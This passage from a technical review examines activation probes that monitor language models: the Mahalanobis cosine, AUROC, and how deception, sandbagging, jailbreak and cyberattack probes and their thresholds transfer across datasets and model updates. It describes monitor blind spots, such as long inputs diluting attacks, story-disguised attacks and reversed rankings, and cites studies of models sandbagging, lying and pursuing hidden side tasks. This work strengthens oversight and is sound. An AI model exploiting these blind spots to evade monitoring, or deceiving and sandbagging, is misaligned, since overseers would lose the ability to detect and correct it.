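where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, with positives and negatives together. Just as uᵀΣu is the variance of the first probe's scores, uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores. The whole expression is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the new data. The earlier probes with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) had an ordinary cosine of −0.28, but their scores had a correlation of 0.67 on data with variances 9 and 1. That correlation is their Mahalanobis cosine.

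The Mahalanobis distance between points uses Σ⁻¹ instead, because whitening changes points and probes in opposite ways. If an entry has a standard deviation of 10, whitening divides its values by 10, so a probe needs ten times the weight on that entry to give the same scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary cosine between two probe directions after this adjustment. Weights on entries that barely vary then count for little, which is appropriate because they barely affect the scores.

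### Why it tracks AUROC

Ying and colleagues derived how this cosine relates to AUROC. Suppose half of the new inputs are positives. Let δ be the difference between the class means and W the within-class covariance, so that Σ = W + ¼δδᵀ. The old probe u has separation d′ on the new data. The reference probe is the Fisher direction v = W⁻¹δ, which has the largest possible separation, D.

The length of u doesn't affect the cosine, so we can choose it to make uᵀWu = 1, which gives uᵀδ = d′. From the definition of v, we also have Wv = δ and δᵀv = D². The three parts of the cosine are then

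uᵀΣv = d′ + ¼d′D² = d′(1 + D²/4),

uᵀΣu = 1 + d′²/4,

vᵀΣv = D² + ¼D⁴ = D²(1 + D²/4).

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

cosine = (d′/D) × √((1 + D²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)).

As D grows, √(1 + D²/4)/D approaches ½, so the cosine approaches

d′/√(4 + d′²).

If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). Both quantities rise steeply around d′ = 0 and level off at high separations, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

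| d′ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The number 0.564 is 1/√π, the slope of the curve at d′ = 0. The line must depart from the curve at higher cosines, because it reaches 1.06 at a cosine of 1 and an AUROC can't exceed 1. At d′ = 5, the AUROC is 0.9998, but the line gives 1.02.

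The expression d′/√(4 + d′²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels (1 for positives, 0 for negatives) when the classes are equally common. This is expected because a reference probe with a very large D scores all positives nearly the same and all negatives nearly the same, relative to the gap between the two groups, so its scores are essentially the labels on a different scale.

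### Tests on real probes

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* first reported the relation, without explaining it. The paper trained probes on ten datasets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested each probe on the other datasets. Five datasets contained true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and the other five covered different kinds of lying. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

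The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, whether or not the ranking carried over. The probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while a probe for sycophantic lying scored only 0.60 on definitions. Because the activations hardly varied in most directions, much of a probe's weight vector barely affected its scores but still counted fully in the ordinary cosine.

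Ying and colleagues extended the test to 24 datasets in three domains, and to two more models. They computed the cosine on one half of each new dataset and the AUROC on the other half. These are the R² values, including a version that uses only each entry's variance and leaves out the correlations:

| Domain and model | Mahalanobis | Variances only | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
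| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.530 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

The truthfulness and gender rows each cover one broad concept across datasets. The general language tasks include sentiment, topic and common-sense reasoning, so many of those pairs involve different concepts. The ordinary cosine was practically useless as a predictor for these tasks.

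These results are less of a forecast than they may seem. Computing the cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new data, and anyone who has such examples can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The separation D was also above 20 for every dataset, although an AUROC of 0.95 on fresh examples requires only 2.3. Ying and colleagues measured D on the same examples they used to compute the Fisher direction, and there were always fewer examples than entries in an activation, so almost perfect separation was guaranteed. The reference probe's scores were therefore probably close to the labels, in which case the result mostly shows that an old probe's correlation with the labels in one half of a dataset predicts its AUROC in the other half. The Mahalanobis cosine is still much better than the ordinary one for judging whether two probes score examples similarly.

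### When the line breaks down

If the cosine is computed with the within-class covariance W instead of Σ, it is exactly d′/D, which doesn't level off as AUROC does and depends on each dataset's D. On the truthfulness data, using W lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83. Using a difference-of-means probe as the reference lowered it to 0.79, because the derivation requires a reference close to the Fisher direction.

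When classes are weakly separated, the relationship between a probe's cosine and its AUROC differs from dataset to dataset. If the best possible probe has D = 2, an old probe with d′ = 1 has a cosine of 0.63 and an AUROC of 0.76. On a well-separated dataset, the same cosine would correspond to an AUROC of 0.88. In simulated data with D between 0.1 and 2, a single line fitted to all the datasets had an R² of 0.67.

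Class imbalance has a similar effect. When a share π of the inputs is positive, π(1 − π) replaces the ¼ in the formula. For a probe with d′ = 2 on a well-separated dataset, the cosine falls from 0.71 with balanced classes to 0.20 when 1% of inputs are positive, while the AUROC remains 0.92. In simulations where positives made up between 50% and 0.4% of the data, R² was 0.84. Someone monitoring a rare concept should therefore weight both classes equally when computing Σ, because otherwise a low cosine may only reflect the low base rate.

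### Ranking failures between kinds of deception

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for each of the five kinds of truth ranked statements of the other kinds well, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, where the model drops its own answer to a science question because a self-described expert prefers another. In the other, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as a lie because it breaks the user's expectation.

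A probe trained on this second kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually gave true statements higher lying scores than false ones. This would be expected if the probe learned to detect literal truth, because the "lies" in its training data were true.

The sycophancy result seems to depend partly on how developers train chat models. Probes for four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, which has only learned to predict text, but 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59.

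A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them, so the model does contain a direction that works for all these kinds of truth and lying, but probes trained on one kind don't find it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because the ordinary cosines between its probes were close to zero. That is weak evidence, because the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to ranking. But the paper also reports that performance dropped substantially even when probes were trained on every task except the one they were tested on. The two findings are compatible, because the joint probe had seen examples of every kind it was tested on, and a general direction can exist even if it is hard to find from other tasks.

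*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests matching the probe to the kind of deception. It trains probes in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using prompts based on a taxonomy of deception, and tests them on ten deception datasets. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, which was 0.108 above a generic deception probe. This is an upper limit, because each probe was chosen based on its results on that same dataset.

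Probes may also transfer poorly because many training sets contain lies that the monitored model didn't come up with itself. Anthropic tested this by getting open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuning the same models, rather than training probes, to recognise those lies. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but was only about 0.70–0.75 on other kinds.

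### From roleplay to sandbagging

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes in Llama-3.3-70B. In *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, a blogger trained probes in five smaller models on the study's roleplay data, in which the model plays characters who may lie, and tested them on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so deceptive answers usually scored lower than honest ones. The small models were given the 70B model's responses instead of generating their own.

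If the relation between AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine holds here, these probes would have cosines between about −0.58 and −0.39 with a good sandbagging probe. Reversing their signs would give AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.843, but an operator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the signs were wrong.

The roleplay responses were free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses were answers to multiple-choice questions, so the blogger tested whether the format mattered. In Llama-3.2-3B, one probe used the average activation over the whole response and another used the average over its last four tokens. Both then scored the original sandbagging responses and versions that replaced each response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer. The AUROCs were:

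| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Averaging fewer tokens was enough to remove the reversal on the original responses, though 0.577 is still close to chance. The fixed sentence brought one probe closer to chance and made the other reverse the ranking. It also removed the model's reasoning, so it changed more than the format.

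Another problem with the sandbagging data is that nearly all the deceptive answers came from one collection of questions and nearly all the honest ones from another. Ranking the answers by collection alone gave an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that responds to the topic could therefore rank the answers very well or very badly without detecting deception.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained probes on roleplay and tested them on sandbagging. They used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, but read activations from a later layer and standardised each entry. Their AUROC was 0.606. So the reversal in that model depends on how one builds the probe as well as on the two kinds of deception.

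### Choosing better coordinates

Yoo and Skapars then asked whether a probe would transfer better if it saw only some of the information in the activations. They found the 100 directions along which the roleplay activations varied most and trained new probes on subsets of them. To choose a subset without using the new data, they showed a language model the roleplay examples that scored highest and lowest along each direction. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to generalise, and they kept the 19 directions with the best ratings. They compared this with a search that used labels from the new data to pick directions, although the probe's weights still came from roleplay. The table gives AUROCs for sandbagging and for reports in which a model may hide its insider trading:

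| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Roleplay, directions chosen by language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Roleplay, directions chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Roleplay data alone can evidently produce a fairly good sandbagging probe if you know which directions to use. Keeping the directions the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, because those were the ones that failed to transfer. The directions the language model chose worked well for insider trading but closed only a quarter of the gap for sandbagging.

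In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took the directions from personas instead. They had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and answer the same questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. Projecting an activation onto these directions gives three numbers, its persona coordinates, which were the only inputs to the new probes.

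These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, and the gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as one might expect after discarding nearly all of the activation. Mahadik and Skapars also built a shared set of coordinates from deceptive and sycophantic characters, which improved many transfers across datasets of both behaviours. This is more direct evidence about different concepts than most studies here provide.

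Persona coordinates therefore seem to help, but the evidence comes from only two small models, and none of the ten datasets involved sandbagging. The five sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each. With 40 examples and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.08, so many individual gains could be noise. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the model's persona, and that probes may get worse as the model moves away from its usual assistant persona.

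More varied training data may help more than special coordinates. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of true and false statements. They tested the probes on AI agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the opposite answer. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

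On two collections of such tasks, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and performance improved with more training data. The probes could also distinguish a model that lied when it denied having a hidden goal from one that gave the same denial truthfully. But their best probes were small neural networks that read many tokens and layers, so the results don't show that a linear probe would transfer as well with the same data.

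### Why good ranking doesn't settle the threshold

The old threshold can fail even when the ranking is perfectly preserved. Changing every score from s to as + c, with a positive a, changes neither the AUROC nor the Mahalanobis cosine. In the cosine formula, a cancels between the numerator and denominator, and c doesn't appear. Shifting every activation by a constant vector m also leaves both measures unchanged, because it adds u·m to every score and doesn't affect the covariance Σ.

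Suppose the deception probe's threshold is 2.33, which gave a 1% false-positive rate on the original data. Here is what happens on four new datasets where d′ is still 2, if a good reference probe separates each dataset well:

| New scores | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| All 2 higher | 0.71 | 0.92 | 37% | 95% |
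| All 2 lower | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.0007% | 1% |
| All doubled | 0.71 | 0.92 | 12% | 80% |

Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on new background inputs would bring the false-positive rate back to 1% in each case. An operator who looked only at the cosine and the AUROC would not see that this was necessary.

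## Whether thresholds carry over to other concepts, datasets and models

An operator can reuse a threshold in three ways. In concept transfer, the operator applies a threshold chosen for one concept, such as deception, to the probe for another, such as threats, in the same model. In dataset transfer, the probe and the model stay the same but the inputs change. In model transfer, the probe and its threshold move to a new version of the model. Nearly all published measurements are of dataset or model transfer.

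### From one concept to another

Very few studies apply one threshold to several concept probes in the same model. Systems that monitor many concepts usually give each concept its own threshold, as GAVEL does, so they don't test whether a shared threshold would work.

The closest work to a direct test is *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026). They built probes for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and healthcare privacy. Each probe was the difference between class means, rescaled to length 1. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average AUROC was 0.952 when each domain used its own probe and 0.943 when it used another domain's, so the probes ranked examples almost as well in other domains as in their own.

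The thresholds did not carry over between domains. Catching 95% of violations gave a false-positive rate of about 18% when each domain had its own threshold, but 77–94% when one threshold was fixed across domains. Probabilities from a Platt curve also carried over poorly, with an expected calibration error of 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains.

These domains are hardly separate concepts, however. The 20 directions varied along only about 1.5 effective dimensions, compared with 18 for random directions. Deleting the rule from the text, or replacing it with one from another domain, didn't lower the AUROC. The probes apparently respond to a general impression of wrongdoing, so the experiment is closer to testing one concept on different datasets. Thresholds would probably carry over less well between deception and threats, because their probes can also differ in direction, and therefore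 in how widely their background scores spread.

### From one dataset to another

A probe's detection rate can fall sharply when its threshold is applied to a different dataset. Tsatsos trained harmful-request probes in four base models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench, in the four models.

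Overfitting probably explains part of this drop. The probes were trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, so the threshold seems to come from their scores on training data, and such scores tend to be too extreme. The default threshold of zero caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts, so the stricter threshold must have been well above zero, by 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations if the toxic prompts' scores follow a bell curve. A threshold for 90% detection on unseen XSTest prompts, where the AUROC was about 0.9, would normally be below zero.

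The probes also ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones less reliably on OR-Bench, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, so a new threshold could only partly solve the problem. If the scores for toxic and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 has to flag about 70% of harmless prompts to catch 90% of toxic ones.

False-positive rates can change just as much. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreak attempts in four chat models. For each detector they set a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. Finally, they reset the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for a logistic regression probe, with detection rates averaged over 12 families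 of jailbreak:

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but all four rates are higher. If only the mean of the negatives' scores changed, a rise of just 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations would be enough to produce them. One likely reason for the shift is that the probes had trained on other Dolly prompts as negatives, which would give Dolly unusually low scores. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

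Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to around 5%, but detection rates fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The high detection rates in the third column came partly from a threshold that was looser than intended.

### Very long inputs

The length of an input can shift its score even if the probe reads every token the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions.

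Their validation data deliberately differed from their test data. The ordinary prompts used for validation had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test did. None of the validation prompts were long, but the long prompts in the test of ordinary traffic averaged over 900,000 tokens. The same threshold gave these error rates on short and long inputs:

| Probe | Short: false positives | Long: false positives | Short: missed attacks | Long: missed attacks |
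|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging token scores dilutes a short attack, while taking the highest score causes more false alarms as inputs get longer. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, the typical maximum rises from 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens to 4.8 for 900,000. One probe that added up the maxima from 20 components flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones.

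The last probe in the table, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, avoids most of this shift without training on long examples. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but required 22 times the resources. Neither solution helps with every change of data. At the same threshold, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

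### Four benchmarks with certified thresholds

Choosing a threshold carefully doesn't prevent these problems if the data change. Gao applied the certification rule described earlier to activation probes on four benchmarks. One contains the high-stakes inputs of McKenzie and colleagues, and another contains requests that a model may refuse. In AgentDojo, an AI agent reads tool results containing hidden instructions, and the probe predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, the probe predicts whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task.

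Each benchmark had its own probe and thresholds, so this is again dataset transfer, from a calibration sample to other examples in the same benchmark. The results for the main activation probe were:

| Benchmark | Calibration negatives | AUROC | 5% target: false positives / detection | 10% target: false positives / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
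| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On the first two benchmarks, false-positive rates stayed within their targets, but detection rates fell short of the 80% Gao had required in advance. ST-WebAgentBench had too few negatives to certify even a 10% false-positive rate, so the monitor raised no alarms.

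On AgentDojo, the target false-positive rate was 10%, but the activation probe's rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). A monitor that reads text reached 20%, both alone and when Gao combined it with the probe, so the problem wasn't limited to activations. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should give a false-positive rate of about 5% on average, so the overshoot is larger than the 10% target suggests. If the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would be 0.2%.

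The alarms on AgentDojo were also concentrated in the suite of tasks set in the chat application Slack. At the 5% target, all the monitors' detections and both of the text monitor's false alarms were in that suite. The text monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3% in Slack and 2.7% overall. A certified threshold limits only the average false-positive rate, so a team whose work resembles the Slack tasks could see one several times higher.

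### A perfect AUROC and no alarms

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports the most extreme mismatch between ranking and alarms. One of its probes was a direction that separated a fine-tuned coding model's activations from its base model's with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe's score never crossed the threshold, either just before the model's turn in 143 contexts or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that someone else had started. If those 342 cases are independent, we can be 95% confident that the detection rate on similar ones is below 0.9%.

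A lower threshold would produce alarms, but possibly in the wrong places. The AUROC of 1.000 measures how well the probe tells two models apart, which is a different task from predicting what one model will do next. Fomin and colleagues found that, in another model, probes could identify the subject of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best probe for future behaviour reached only 0.801. The result therefore combines dataset transfer with a change in what counts as a positive, and recalibration can't correct for that change.

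### From one model to its successor

Tsatsos also applied the probes, unchanged, to DeepSeek's distilled versions of the same four base models, which had been trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The changes in AUROC on OR-Bench ranged from −0.015 to +0.042. But at the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 29–42% in the base models.

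Distillation preserved the ranking even though it rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 31–35°. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, rotation alone would leave the old probe with 82–86% of the available separation. On XSTest, the probes kept 88–98%. The false-positive rate can still change, because shifting every score by the same amount preserves the ranking but can move safe prompts across a fixed threshold.

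Ranking is less stable for some other concepts. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe in each of two models and applied them after 12 kinds of update. Some updates only quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. This rarely mattered: the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning caused a drop of that size in 43–54% of tests, depending on the method. Over all updates, the results for each concept were:

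| Probe | Median AUROC before | Tests with a drop of 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | −13.8 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | −8.7 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | −6.9 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | −1.7 points |

The last column is measured at a fixed false-positive rate, so these losses remain even if the operator resets the threshold after the update. The refusal probe was trained on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used, so the stability of the harmful-request probes may not be typical of other concepts.

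The differences between the rows are themselves a problem for an operator with many probes. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a score of 3 means the same thing for personal information and for refusal. Fine-tuning may leave the refusal score almost unchanged but make the personal information score much less informative, and the operator couldn't tell this from the two scores.

### Finding out what has changed

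Take the deception probe again, with its threshold of 2.33. On new data, the negatives' scores may have a different mean, spread or shape. The operator can keep the old threshold, correct for the new mean, recompute the whole z-score, or use the new 99th percentile. With plenty of new negatives, the false-positive rates would be:

| Change in the negatives | Old threshold | New mean | New mean and spread | New percentile |
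|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 higher | 9.2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Spread 1.5 times as large | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Skewed (exponential), same mean and spread | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1% |

To find the cause, the operator can compare the old and new means, then the standard deviations, and then the highest percentiles of the two sets of z-scores. If the percentiles still differ noticeably, the shape of the score distribution has changed.

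If scores are normally distributed, recomputing their mean and spread from 50 new negatives typically gives a false-positive rate between 0.5% and 2.0% for a 1% target. Percentiles need far more data, so an operator might start with z-scores based on the new mean and spread, then switch to percentiles once enough negatives are available.

The shape of the score distribution seems to have changed on AgentDojo. None of the 75 negative cases exceeded the stricter threshold, which was the second-highest calibration score, but 14 exceeded the fifth-highest. If all the scores had moved up by the same amount, a few would probably have passed the stricter threshold too. This diagnosis is tentative because there are so few scores near the top.

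### What new negatives can't repair

Resetting the threshold on new negatives can restore the false-positive rate, but the effect on detection depends on whether the positives' scores have shifted too. The deception probe originally caught 37% of positives. If scores in both classes rise by 1, raising the threshold to 3.33 keeps detection at 37%. If only the negatives' scores rise, the same threshold lowers detection to 9%.

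Detection also drops to 9% if the positives' scores fall by 1 and the negatives' scores stay the same. New negatives can't reveal this problem, so an operator also needs at least some new positives. Positives can score lower on a new dataset, as the toxic OR-Bench prompts did compared with the unsafe XSTest prompts.

The share of positives a threshold catches also depends on how their scores are distributed. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a family of jailbreaks that add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-2, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.882 for this family. If the scores of positives and negatives had followed bell curves of equal width, the probe would have caught about 47% of the attacks at its measured false-positive rate of 4.0%. It caught 0.2%, even though the threshold was set using real users' prompts.

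A different detector in the same model shows how this can happen. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks' scores evidently lay close together, just below the first threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have worked for this detector, but an operator would need labelled attacks to know that.

Sometimes a probe ranks examples too poorly for any threshold to work well. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five activation probes meant to detect risky requests. They had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on broad comparisons, but only 0.701–0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the original thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 48–69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds from labelled pairs still left an error rate of 23–33%.

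If a model update has damaged the ranking, an operator may be able to repair the activations instead of the scores. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 tests where an update had damaged a probe, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. For personal information, the typical AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Shuffling the pairs of activations before fitting the map made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on pairing each prompt's new activations with its own old ones.

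This repair requires access to the old model, and it works only if the new model still represents the concept. Duan measured the AUROC after the repair but didn't test the old thresholds. A map that recovers the ranking may still get the spread of the scores slightly wrong, so the operator should check the threshold on new negatives.

### Whether a stable ranking is enough for triage

Threshold transfer arguably matters little if a probe still ranks inputs well, because resetting its threshold then takes only a few hundred ordinary inputs and no retraining. For triage, where the probe only selects inputs for closer inspection, the operator could do without a fixed threshold and review the highest-scoring 1% of each day's traffic.

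Reviewing a fixed share of the highest scores works well when all the scores shift together. For a probe with a separation of 2 and a concept that makes up 1% of traffic, reviewing the top 1% of scores sets the threshold at about 2.47 and catches 32% of the concept's cases. If every score then rose by 2, the old threshold would send 33% of traffic to the reviewers, while the top-1% rule would still send 1% and catch the same cases.

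Triage also makes mistakes less serious, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. Inputs below the lower one pass, inputs above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. When about 8% of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Frequent recalibration and a second check may well be enough for probes like those of Tsatsos, whose ranking survived distillation.

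The argument is weaker when the base rate changes. If the concept in the example rises to 10% of traffic, the top-1% rule catches fewer than 10% of cases, because it flags only 1% of traffic. The old fixed threshold would still catch 32%, but the queue would be longer. The top-1% rule also makes the increase harder to notice, since the number of alarms stays the same.

Recalibration takes more work when several concepts share one queue. Reviewing the top 1% for each concept doesn't account for how rare the concepts are. Ranking the alarms by probability instead requires new labelled examples for every concept whose calibration has changed.

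The two-threshold system can also miss attacks that start to score lower, as the long ones did with averaging probes. If their scores fall below the lower threshold, they pass without being checked by the language model. An operator can look for such misses by sending the language model a random sample of the low-scoring inputs too. But if one in 1,000 of those inputs is an attack, the sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.
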